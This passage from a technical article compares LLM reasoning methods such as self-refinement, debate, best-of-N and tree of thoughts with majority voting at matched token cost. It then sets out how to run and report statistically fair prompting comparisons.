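Wang and colleagues also examined why debate stopped improving. In a debate between six agents, the first six calls are the same as in a vote, because each agent answers independently. After that, the agents read each other's answers, and their answers become more alike with each round. Later calls therefore add less new information than independent samples would, and the agents may settle on a shared mistake.

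Tree of thoughts was the main exception. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 solved 74% of the puzzles with tree of thoughts, compared with 17% when it took a vote over 100 chains of thought. At least one of the 100 chains was right on only 56% of puzzles, so even always picking a correct chain when there was one would have scored lower than tree of thoughts. The method depended on the model's evaluation of partial solutions. When the software chose at random which ones to keep, the top answer was never right.

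With GPT-3.5, the result depends on how answers are scored. Wang and colleagues write that tree of thoughts lagged well behind. Their detailed results support this if any right answer counts, with tree of thoughts scoring 35% against 46%, but it led by 25% to 4% when only the top answer counted.

Each dataset had only 100 questions, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Mirzaei estimates that, with 100 questions, a 95% interval for the difference between two methods would extend about 3 to 8 points either way. Many of the smaller gaps could therefore be noise.

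### Matching each method at its measured cost

Mirzaei repeated the comparison in July 2026 with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. Instead of giving all the methods the same limit, Mirzaei measured how many tokens each one generated and compared it with a vote that cost the same:

1. The model wrote 16 chains of thought for each question.
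2. For various values of *N* from 1 to 16, a program repeatedly picked *N* of the 16 at random and took a vote. Averaging the results gave a curve of accuracy against tokens.
3. Each method answered the same questions, and the program counted everything it wrote, including critiques and messages between agents.
4. The program read the curve at the method's average cost, drawing a straight line between neighbouring values of *N*.

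For example, Self-Refine with the 1.5B model used 1,784 tokens per GSM8K question, about as many as six samples. It scored 72.0%, while the vote scored 78.3% with the same number of tokens, a difference of −6.3 points. Because the curve flattens as *N* grows, the straight lines slightly understate the vote's accuracy, which favors the other methods in this comparison.

Best-of-8 draws eight samples and asks the model which is most likely to be right. "Forced" Reflexion reflects and retries three times, even if the model judges its first answer correct. The table gives each method's lead over the vote in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant after correction for the number of methods in that column.

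| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
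| Forced Reflexion | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Best-of-8 | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |

No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse. After a stricter correction across all 36, only best-of-8 with the 3B model and forced Reflexion with the 7B model remain significantly worse, both on MATH-500. (Parts of the paper's text still count 28 comparisons, from before the 7B model was complete.) The other 26 results don't show that the methods were equal to voting. With 150 questions, the experiment could usually detect only differences of about five or six points, so it could easily have missed a real gain of two or three.

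The +5.7 for plain chain of thought on MATH-500 compares a single greedy response with a single sampled one, so the difference comes from temperature rather than the method. It also suggests that a temperature of 0.7 was too high for the 3B model on that benchmark, and that voting at a lower temperature might have done better.

Self-Refine lost mainly because it used more tokens without improving the answer. In five of the six columns, its accuracy equaled that of a single greedy chain of thought, which is presumably where it started. In the sixth, MATH-500 with the 3B model, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 58.7%. Its three rounds of critique used roughly five to six times as many tokens as the single chain. A vote using that many tokens would have raised accuracy by several points.

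#### Choosing an answer and counting answers

Best-of-8 allows an especially well-controlled test, because a program can take a vote over the same eight samples the model chose from. The next table compares the accuracy of the model's choice and of the vote with the average accuracy of a single sample.

| Model and benchmark | One sample (%) | Model chooses from eight (%) | Vote over the same eight (%) |
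|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1 | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4 | 84.0 | 89.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1 | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

For the two smaller models, choosing from eight solutions was little better than taking one sample, and for the 3B model on MATH-500 it was worse. The 1.5B model picked the first solution in the list about three-quarters of the time, so its choice was often equivalent to a single sample.

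At 7B, the difference between choosing and voting is small enough to be noise, mostly because the model's choice matched the vote more often. It differed from the vote on 8 GSM8K questions and 24 MATH-500 questions, compared with 30 and 55 at 1.5B. When the two differed and exactly one was right, the model's choice was right 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. It would have to be right in more than half of those cases to beat the vote. These percentages are very uncertain because the two differed on so few questions at 7B, and a larger model could do better.

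Counting input tokens makes best-of-8 look worse, because the model has to read all eight solutions before choosing. Mirzaei reconstructed the prompts and repeated the comparison on total tokens. The deficit grew from 7.7 to 9.1 points with the 1.5B model on GSM8K, and from 14.1 to 16.8 points with the 3B model on MATH-500. At 7B, the difference was still too small to distinguish from zero.

#### Truncation and a scoring error

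The generation cap was 1,024 tokens per response. Every GSM8K answer was readable, but some MATH-500 solutions reached the cap before giving an answer. In the worst case, 16.0% of a method's answers were unreadable, and the harness marked them wrong. Methods that return a single response often lost 10% or more of their answers this way. Best-of-8 and debate lost well under 1%, because only some of their responses had to finish. Some of voting's advantage on MATH-500 may therefore come from being less affected by the low cap.

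To check this, Mirzaei repeated the analysis on the questions that every method and every baseline sample had answered. For the 7B model, 109 of the 150 remained. Best-of-8 went from 2.4 points behind the vote to 2.7 points ahead, a statistically significant difference. Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. For the 3B model, Plan-and-Solve's lead grew from 4.9 to 8.5 points and became significant.

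The claim that no method reliably beat voting therefore holds for the full set of questions but not for this subset. The subset isn't a better test, because it leaves out the questions with the longest and usually hardest solutions. Rerunning MATH-500 with a higher cap would be the best way to settle this.

Mirzaei also reports a scoring error that changed best-of-8's result. The analysis program took a vote over any stored list of responses, ignoring the solution the model had chosen. This made best-of-8 appear 0.3 to 3.2 points ahead of the baseline at 1.5B and 3B. Mirzaei found the error after noticing that best-of-8's accuracy matched the vote's to the decimal place in all four columns. Self-Refine's exact ties with chain of thought are worth checking against the stored outputs for a similar error, although critiques that rarely changed an answer would also explain them.

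In an earlier run, prompts containing eight long solutions exceeded the server's context limit, and 151 requests failed. The remaining questions were much easier. On MATH-500, the 1.5B model with chain of thought scored 67.9% on the 78 remaining questions and 47.3% on all 150. Mirzaei reran the failed requests with a larger limit, so the published results include every question.

### Methods that never start

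A method that makes retries optional may never trigger one. Ordinary Reflexion never retried with the 1.5B model, so its gain of 3.9 points on GSM8K can't be due to reflection. When Mirzaei forced the model to reflect, it scored 5.0 points below the vote.

The unforced runs also show how much scores can vary for other reasons. Reflexion and plain chain of thought both used greedy decoding, so without any retries they should have given the same answers. Yet Reflexion scored 74.0% against chain of thought's 72.0% on GSM8K, a gap of three questions, and 46.0% against 47.3% on MATH-500, a gap of two.

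Larger models can also fail to detect their mistakes. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether given answers were correct. On GSM8K it accepted 99.2% of the right answers but rejected only 15.6% of the wrong ones. Its GSM8K judgements were still 93.7% accurate overall, because most of the answers were right. It rejected 46.1% of wrong answers on MATH and 2.9% on HotpotQA. A method that retries only when the model rejects an answer would not correct most of the wrong answers.

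In an experiment by Iacobacci and colleagues, Qwen3-8B was supposed to check its first answer and reflect if it judged the answer wrong, but it usually accepted the answer. On AIME 2024, with a thinking budget of 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 46.7% both with and without the check. With 4,000 tokens, it was 40.0% with the check and 46.7% without it.

Debate can also become inactive when agents keep exchanging messages but rarely change their answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode changed 2.2 to 6.1% of its answers, compared with 42 to 90% for non-reasoning models of similar size. The debate still used 22,346 tokens per question on GSM-Hard, over 12 times as many as a single agent. On one benchmark, its final answers were more accurate than the first-round vote, but the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly fell from 93% to 91%,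 so some correct answers were lost during the debate.

### Debate and voting

In the comparison described earlier from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), a majority vote over five agents' first answers beat debate on average across two small models and seven benchmarks.

The results behind that average differ by subject. The next table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results in a two-round debate where every agent reads all the others' answers.

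| Benchmark | First vote (%) | After debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 76.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 88.7 |
| Professional medicine | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| CommonSenseQA | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| HH-RLHF (preferred replies) | 48.7 | 49.7 |

Debate did much worse than voting on the two mathematical benchmarks, slightly better on four others and the same on one. With Llama-3.1-8B, voting did better on five of the seven. The results are strong evidence against using debate for arithmetic with these models, but elsewhere the two methods were often close. When they tie, voting is still the better choice because debate takes more compute.

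Choi and colleagues also explain why debate might not help. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the agent is more likely to give an answer with a higher count. After each round, it adds one to an answer's count each time it sees that answer. Suppose each agent starts with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. If it reads five answers, an average of three will be right. Its expected counts become 9 and 6, and the probability of a right answer is still 60%. Mathematicians call a process whose expected value stays constant like this a martingale.

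The proof assumes that agents count answers without judging the arguments for them. But advocates of debate usually expect an agent to recognise a better argument, so the theorem can't rule out a benefit. The measurements are better evidence, and they show that the average accuracy of the individual agents stayed roughly flat from one round to the next, as the theory predicts.

Choi and colleagues then changed the rules to give the majority's answer more influence. In one version, each agent had a 30% chance of adopting it. This raised Qwen's average accuracy in the two-round debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, still just below the first vote's 76.9%. When the agents had different roles, debate did better than a vote on the medical questions. A group that included a "doctor" and a "psychologist" scored 84.2% after debate and 82.4% with a vote. On GSM8K, however, a group with roles such as "mathematician"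 and "lawyer" scored 80.3% after debate and 93.7% with a vote.

### One model or several

A thinking budget can also be spent entirely on one response. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela compared this with five systems that split the budget among several agents. One planned a sequence of steps and gave each step to a separate worker, while others used parallel workers or debate. The questions came from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and answering them requires combining several facts. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

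The table gives average accuracy over the four models and two benchmarks. The last column shows the multi-agent system with the highest average at each limit, which was debate in every row except the last.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent (%) | Best multi-agent system (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 |
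| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.3 |

The single agent was three points ahead at 1,000 tokens but less than one point ahead at 5,000 and above. At 100 tokens it was well behind, though Tran and Kiela argue that this limit is too low for useful reasoning. The comparison does not include a majority vote. In the system closest to one, several workers answered independently and a judge chose one of their answers. That system did poorly at low token limits.

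With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, some multi-agent systems did better than the averages suggest. At 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% on MuSiQue, compared with 41.9% for the single agent. But the single agent reached 45.5% when Tran and Kiela asked it to consider several interpretations before answering, so much of debate's lead may have come from making Gemini think longer.

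The experiment gave both systems the same token limit, but they used different amounts. With a 1,000-token limit on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 270 tokens of visible thinking as a single agent and 540 as a sequence of workers. The single agent was right and the sequence wrong on 124 questions, while the reverse happened on 72. The difference in token use strengthens the result here, because the single agent did better with fewer tokens. The token counts are approximate because Google's interface doesn't show exactly how much hidden thinking took place.

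Using several agents helped when the input was badly damaged. Tran and Kiela replaced some of the input's words with random ones and gave it to Qwen3-30B. With 30% replaced, the single agent did better, but with 70% replaced, the sequence of workers was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead but didn't reverse it. Dividing the work may help a model filter out misleading text, which ordinary benchmark questions seldom contain.

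### Evidence in favour of elaborate methods

In December 2025, Iacobacci and colleagues gave evidence for a ceiling on simple methods, mainly from a method called Summary. It has the model answer a question several times, then uses another call to merge the attempts into one answer. The next table combines the results on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at a nominal 24,000 thinking tokens. Each entry is the number of correct answers out of 60.

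| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long response | 38 | 34 | 22 |
| Vote over three responses | 37 | 36 | 25 |
| One round of reflection | 38 | 35 | 19 |
| Summary of three responses | 46 | 37 | 22 |

Summary answered eight more questions correctly than its closest competitors with Qwen3-8B, and one more with Qwen3-4B. With the DeepSeek model, it answered three fewer than the vote. The Qwen3-8B result is promising, but it doesn't show that voting has a general ceiling.

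The vote relied on pattern rules to extract each answer, unlike the other methods, and Iacobacci and colleagues suspect that formatting problems lowered its score. The budgets were also not strictly equal, because they were minimums that a response could exceed. The software enforced them by adding the word "Wait" when a model began to end its reasoning too soon.

Another result, which Iacobacci and colleagues call curious, suggests that differences of several questions can be noise. When Qwen3-8B rejected its own answer, it tried again with no record of the first attempt. At temperature 0 the second answer should have been the same as the first, but with a 2,000-token budget, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 14 to 18 out of 30.

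A larger experiment also found that merging responses worked better than voting. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. They estimated each method's running time from the number of calculations and the time needed to move the model's weights through memory. In their "mixture of agents" method, the same model writes several answers, reads them all, writes several improved versions, and eventually merges these into one answer.

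| Method | Best accuracy within about 20 times the cost of one chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 64.3 |
| Majority vote | 68.7 |
| Debate | 70.0 |
| Mixture of agents | 71.4 |

Self-refinement scored below a single chain of thought, in line with the earlier studies. The vote stopped improving at about ten samples, while the mixture of agents kept improving up to the largest version tested, with four layers of five models each. Wunderlich and colleagues point out that Huang and colleagues tested debate only on GSM8K, with three agents and two rounds, and did not look for the most efficient settings. When Wunderlich and colleagues varied both numbers, adding agents usually helped more than adding rounds.

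The mixture of agents' 2.7-point lead over voting is probably somewhat too large. Each figure in the table is the best result from several versions of a method, chosen using the same questions on which accuracy was measured. The mixture of agents had two settings to vary and voting had only one, so the mixture had more chances to score high by luck. Each score also has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

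Merging could still plausibly beat voting. A vote usually fails when the right answer is in the minority, but a model that reads all the solutions may notice that the minority's reasoning is better. Averaged over all the methods, extra computation raised accuracy from 8.4% to 17.4% on questions that a single chain of thought solved less than a quarter of the time. If the mixture of agents did especially well on these questions, that would explain its lead.

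#### Better ways to judge

Judging the answers can also help if the prompt is better than the one Mirzaei used. In *BOSS* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model samples answers until they mostly agree or until new samples stop producing new answers. If the answers still disagree, the model compares solutions in pairs. It judges each pair up to three times, in random order, and the majority choice wins.

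With Llama-3.1-8B, a vote over the candidates averaged 58.4% on GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Pairwise judging of the same candidates averaged 60.3%, and the full BOSS procedure for scheduling comparisons reached 60.5%. Mirzaei found the opposite for small models, but put all eight solutions in one prompt and asked once, so a preference for the first position could decide the result. Random order and repeated comparisons reduce that problem. Chang and colleagues also used a larger model, and the gap between choosing and voting had nearly closed by 7B in Mirzaei's experiment.

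Judging the same candidates uses extra tokens, so that comparison didn't give the methods equal budgets. Chang and colleagues also gave every method the same limit on input and output tokens, including those used for judging. BOSS was the most accurate in 22 of 24 combinations of model, benchmark and limit. With Llama-3.1-8B and a limit of 4,000 tokens, it beat the strongest competitor on each benchmark by 0.9 to 2.2 points. The methods could still use different amounts within the limit, and BOSS is Chang and colleagues' own method. Even so, the results are good evidence that a carefully designed judge can be worth the tokens it uses.

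A model can also be trained to judge answers. Mirzaei cites a 2025 study by Zhang, Xu and colleagues in which a model of about 7 billion parameters, trained to verify its own answers, beat majority voting. Because training changes the model, this doesn't show that a prompt can do the same. Training also takes compute that the number of tokens per question doesn't include.

#### Open-ended tasks and stronger models

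There is much less evidence for tasks without a single right answer. Choi and colleagues tried debate on news summaries with Qwen2.5-7B and measured how many words the summaries shared with reference versions. The best single agent scored 27.6 out of 100, and the best agent after three rounds of debate scored 28.3. On a stricter measure that also counts word order, the best score fell from 18.7 to 18.5 after debate. The single agent had a much smaller budget, so this wasn't an equal-budget comparison, and word overlap is a crude measure of a summary's quality.

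Most of these experiments also used models much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026. Tran and Kiela tested several Gemini versions on MuSiQue without limiting thinking tokens. Newer models were generally more accurate, and the single agent was usually slightly more accurate than the sequence of workers. This suggests the result isn't specific to one weak model, but without a token limit, the two methods weren't compared at equal budgets.

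## How to design and report a fair comparison

Researchers could have avoided many of the problems in these experiments by making a few decisions before the main run. A comparison between self-critique and a majority vote using the same number of tokens can serve as an example.

### The procedure in order

1. Write down the claim before running anything, including the two methods, the model, the kind of question, the unit of cost and the main score. "Self-critique beats a vote with the same number of generated tokens on school arithmetic" is specific enough to turn out false. Without a written claim, a researcher who tries three benchmarks and two units of cost can end up reporting whichever of the six results looks best.
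2. Fix the model version, the test questions and the inference software, and rerun the baseline instead of copying its score from an earlier paper. Otherwise a difference in software can look like a difference between methods.
3. Choose the stop strings and the generation cap on separate questions. Verma recommends raising the cap until truncation is close to zero and accuracy is within a preset tolerance of its plateau. The method with the longest responses needs the highest cap, and the other methods can have the same one. This keeps truncation from penalizing the wordier method. Using separate questions keeps the researcher from picking a cap that happens to favour one method on the test.
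4. Save the full text, stop reason and token counts of every call, including critiques and discarded samples. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains how to do this in Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which can generate all the responses first and score the saved file later. Without the saved text, correcting an extraction error means paying for a new run.
5. Mark a sample of each method's responses by hand, without knowing which method wrote them, and compare the marks with the harness's. Responses that the harness marked right can reveal false credit, and those it marked wrong can reveal missed answers. This check is fairly coarse, because finding no errors in 100 responses is still compatible with an error rate of about 3%.
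6. Score the saved text again with a second reasonable rule. If the winner changes, the result depends on the scoring, and someone has to read the responses on which the rules disagree.
7. Plot accuracy against cost for plain sampling, from a single response to votes over many, as Mirzaei did. The curve shows how much accuracy extra computation adds without the new method.
8. Compare each method with that curve at the method's own measured cost. An equal limit isn't enough, since methods rarely use the same share of it.

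It also helps to test the procedure on a case where there is no real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing two samples from the same model. For prompting methods, a researcher could run the vote twice with different random seeds and treat the runs as two methods. If repeated tests often find a clear difference, something in the harness or the statistics is wrong.

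### Inference software

The 16.6-point difference between inference engines mentioned earlier comes from *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026), which ran five open models on five engines and on a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. The difference was for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, which scored 78.5% on GSM8K with transformers and 61.9% with Ollama. The model scored 73.5% with LMDeploy, and its scores with the other three engines were within 0.3 points of its score with transformers.

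Most of the 16.6-point gap came from Ollama's default settings. Ollama added a beginning-of-text token to the prompt, even in the mode meant to leave prompts unchanged, and removing it raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens already in the text. Switching the penalty off raised accuracy by 11.7 points, which makes sense because a worked solution has to repeat numbers. The two gains add up to more than 16.6 points, so they must overlap.

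Using the same engine for both methods is necessary but may not be enough. Pape and colleagues compared engines rather than prompts, but a repetition penalty would probably do more harm to a long chain of thought than to a bare number. It could bias a comparison between prompts that ask for one or the other, even if every run used Ollama.

Rounding in the engines' calculations caused other differences, which were smaller and less predictable. One source of these was prefix caching, the engines' own form of prompt caching. Switching it off raised the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA Diamond by 3.5 points (seven of 198 questions) with Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 points (one question) with llama.cpp. In self-critique and debate, the model reprocesses a lot of text, so caching may affect these methods more than plain samples.

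Repeating a run doesn't reveal such problems. Pape and colleagues ran each configuration with twelve random seeds. The DeepSeek model's GSM8K score on Ollama had a standard deviation of 0.00 across those runs, but it was 16.6 points below the reference.

Papers often omit the information needed to match their software. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that ran open models locally. Of the 2,257 that released no code, only 36% named the engine they used to run the models.

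Hardware and evaluation frameworks can also change measured accuracy. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran the same models on five computing clusters, and one small model's accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points. Another model scored 22.2% with one evaluation framework and 17.7% with another on the same test, a difference of only four answers over three runs of 30 questions.

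### Equal tuning effort

Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts for self-critique and one for the vote, scores them all on the same 200 test questions and reports the best self-critique prompt. Suppose all 21 are equally good, and the difference between any two scores has a standard error of 2.7 points. Each score then has an independent random error with a standard deviation of about 2.7/√2 = 1.9 points. If these errors are normally distributed, the largest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero. The best self-critique prompt will therefore beat the vote by about 1.87 × 1.9 = 3.6 points on average, even though it is no better.

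Choosing the prompt on separate questions removes this bias, because good luck on those questions doesn't carry over to the test. But the search effort is still unequal. If the prompts differ in quality, the best of 20 will usually be better than the only one tried for the vote, and self-critique will get credit for the longer search. Both methods should have the same number of candidate prompts, tested on the same development questions.

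When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1, accuracy changed by up to 15 points. It changed by up to 8 points when they varied top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens. They recommend finding the best sampling settings for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. For prompting methods, this means tuning the temperature separately for each method, since voting needs varied responses and a single answer doesn't.

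### The difference and its uncertainty

Suppose the final test has 200 questions. Both methods are right on 121 and both are wrong on 49. Only self-critique is right on 19, and only the vote is right on 11. Self-critique therefore scores 70% and the vote 66%, a difference of 4 percentage points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each question first. Here it is +1 on 19 questions, −1 on 11 and 0 on the other 170. The average is 0.04, and the methods disagree on 30/200 = 0.15 of the questions, so the standard error is

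√((0.15 − 0.04²)/200) = 0.027, or 2.7 points.

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −1.3 to +9.3 points. It includes zero, so we can't conclude from this test that self-critique is better. The 30 questions on which the methods disagree support the same conclusion. If each method were equally likely to win such a question, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 11 would occur about 20% of the time.

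The test hasn't shown that the methods are equally good either, because the interval still includes a 9-point advantage. To claim equality, a researcher should set a margin in advance, say 2 points either way, and show that the whole interval lies inside it.

An unpaired analysis ignores the fact that both methods answered the same questions. It combines the standard errors of the two scores, 3.24 and 3.35 points, into √(3.24² + 3.35²) = 4.66 points. The interval then runs from −5.1 to +13.1, much wider than before. Miller gives the relation between the two analyses:

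paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × *ρ* × SE₁ × SE₂),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two scores' standard errors and *ρ* is the correlation between the methods' results on individual questions. In this example *ρ* is 0.66. Two prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same hard questions, so pairing usually helps a great deal. It needs the result on every question, which is one reason Pape and colleagues want researchers to publish per-question scores.

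With the same rate of disagreement and a true difference of 4 points, a paired test would need about 730 questions to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. It's better to work out this number before running the test, using the disagreement rate on the development questions.

These formulas assume the questions are independent. DROP asks many questions about each passage, so a model that misreads one passage may get several wrong at once. When Miller allowed for this with clustered standard errors, which treat each passage as a group, DROP's standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Researchers can make the corrections with *evalci* (2026), a software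 library for paired and clustered comparisons.

### Variation between runs

A random seed is the number that starts the sampling process, and a different seed gives different responses. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested a small DeepSeek model on AIME 2024 with ten seeds and found an average accuracy of 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. On MATH-500, which has far more questions, the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.3 points.

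Variation this large can look like progress. The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15% from training the DeepSeek model further. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs, one version of Open-RS scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, almost the same as the original model's 28.7%. DeepScaleR, trained from the same original model, still scored clearly higher, at 37.0%. These were tests of training methods, but the same problem affects a new prompt tested with one seed on 30 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks of this size.

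More seeds can't make up for having few questions. In Miller's analysis, the variance of a score is

(*V*_q + *V*_r/*K*)/*n*,

where *n* is the number of questions and *K* the number of responses to each. *V*_q is the variance in difficulty between questions, and *V*_r is the average variance between responses to the same question. If the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, *V*_q is 1/12 and *V*_r is 1/6. Going from one response to four then halves the variance, but even unlimited responses can't reduce it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions always halves it.

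With several runs, the researcher should average each method's results on a question before taking the difference. Treating ten runs of 30 questions as 300 independent questions would make the interval far too narrow. (For a vote, one run means drawing and counting a whole new set of samples.)

Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores can backfire. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test where the chance of a right answer is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so its answer to each question is either always right or always wrong. This removes the variation between runs but triples *V*_q, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs cannot reduce *V*_q.

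### Several comparisons at once

A test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of showing a difference where none exists. If a researcher tests ten methods that have no effect, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Comparisons with a shared baseline aren't fully independent, but the risk still grows with the number of tests.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, a difference is significant only if its p-value is below 0.005. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good. Holm's correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It applies the 0.005 threshold only to the smallest p-value, then 0.05/9 to the next, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold.

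When correcting for multiple comparisons, a researcher should count every model, benchmark and budget on which they tested for an improvement, including those left out of the paper. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids most of this correction, and the researcher can present the others as exploratory.

### What evaluators do in 2026

Artificial Analysis and the research institute Epoch AI test models independently and publish their methods. They compare models rather than prompts but must make many of the same choices.

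Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis treat badly formatted answers very differently. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI gives no credit unless the response contains a line of the form "Answer: C". As a result, three older models scored 13 to 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a prompt that asks for the same kind of line, but if the line is missing, the software tries eight other patterns and takes the last match. This recovers the C from "I would choose C." But one of the patterns accepts any capital letter before a full stop, so a response that names no option and ends with "DNA." could count as an A. Because the strict rule lowers *r* and the loose one raises *f*, a researcher comparing prompts could reasonably score the responses under both.

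Artificial Analysis uses GPT-5.6 Luna to grade open-ended answers, such as those on HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam. It chose this model after checking candidate graders against human judgement.

The number of repeats also varies. Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond once and a set of 40 physics problems five times, which makes sense because the smaller test has more random error. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and shows error bars of one standard error. Doubling these bars gives roughly a 95% interval. Over 16 runs, Epoch AI measured 55% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had reported at 65%. It attributes the gap to differences in settings but couldn't identify which ones, because developers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures. Epoch AI publishes most of its own logs, which contain the prompt, response and score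 for each question.

Neither organisation says that it matches budgets between models. Artificial Analysis lets reasoning models write as much as their developers allow, and it publishes what its tests cost. This approach is useful for choosing a model, but it can't show whether a prompting method improves accuracy more than extra computation alone would.

Inspect has better tools for that purpose. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, it records token use and can limit tokens, money or time per question. It can also limit a weighted sum of tokens. The documentation's example counts each input token as a tenth of an output token, but a fifth would be closer to the actual cost at the prices it lists for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which are $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

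UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* for Inspect counts an unreadable answer from the tested model as wrong, but leaves a response out of the average if the grader's verdict is unreadable. That is reasonable for a single model, because its score shouldn't fall when the grader fails. But it can skew a comparison of prompting methods if the grader fails more often on long self-critiques than on short answers, because the average then leaves out more responses from one method than from the other. With repeated runs, Inspect's default averaging can hide these omissions, since a question with one right response and one ungraded response counts as fully right.

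The "mode" option for combining repeated runs can also mislead researchers. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* defines it as the most common score, not the most common answer. Suppose five responses to the baker's question give 18, 18, 9, 24 and 33. A majority vote returns 18, which is correct, but the "mode" option marks the question wrong because three of the five responses are wrong. A researcher testing self-consistency should find the most common answer first and then score it.

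### What to report

| Item | Details to give |
|---|---|
| Claim | The methods, unit of cost and main comparison, with a note on whether the researcher chose them before the test |
| Model and software | Exact model version, numerical precision, engine and version, hardware and chat format; for a hosted model, the provider, date and settings |
| Questions | Number and source, which ones served for tuning, and any groups of related questions |
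| Tuning | Number of prompts and settings tried for each method |
| Generation | Temperature, stop strings, cap, typical and longest response lengths, and truncation rate for each method |
| Scoring | Extraction rule, grader, treatment of missing answers, parse rate and hand-checked error rate for each method, and results under a second rule |
| Samples | Number per question, how the method combines them, the rule for ties, and the number of repeated runs |
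| Cost | Calls, input tokens, output tokens including hidden reasoning, and price per question |
| Result | Accuracy of each method, the plain-sampling curve, the paired difference at equal cost with its 95% interval, and the number of comparisons made |
| Data | Prompts, code, raw responses and per-question scores |
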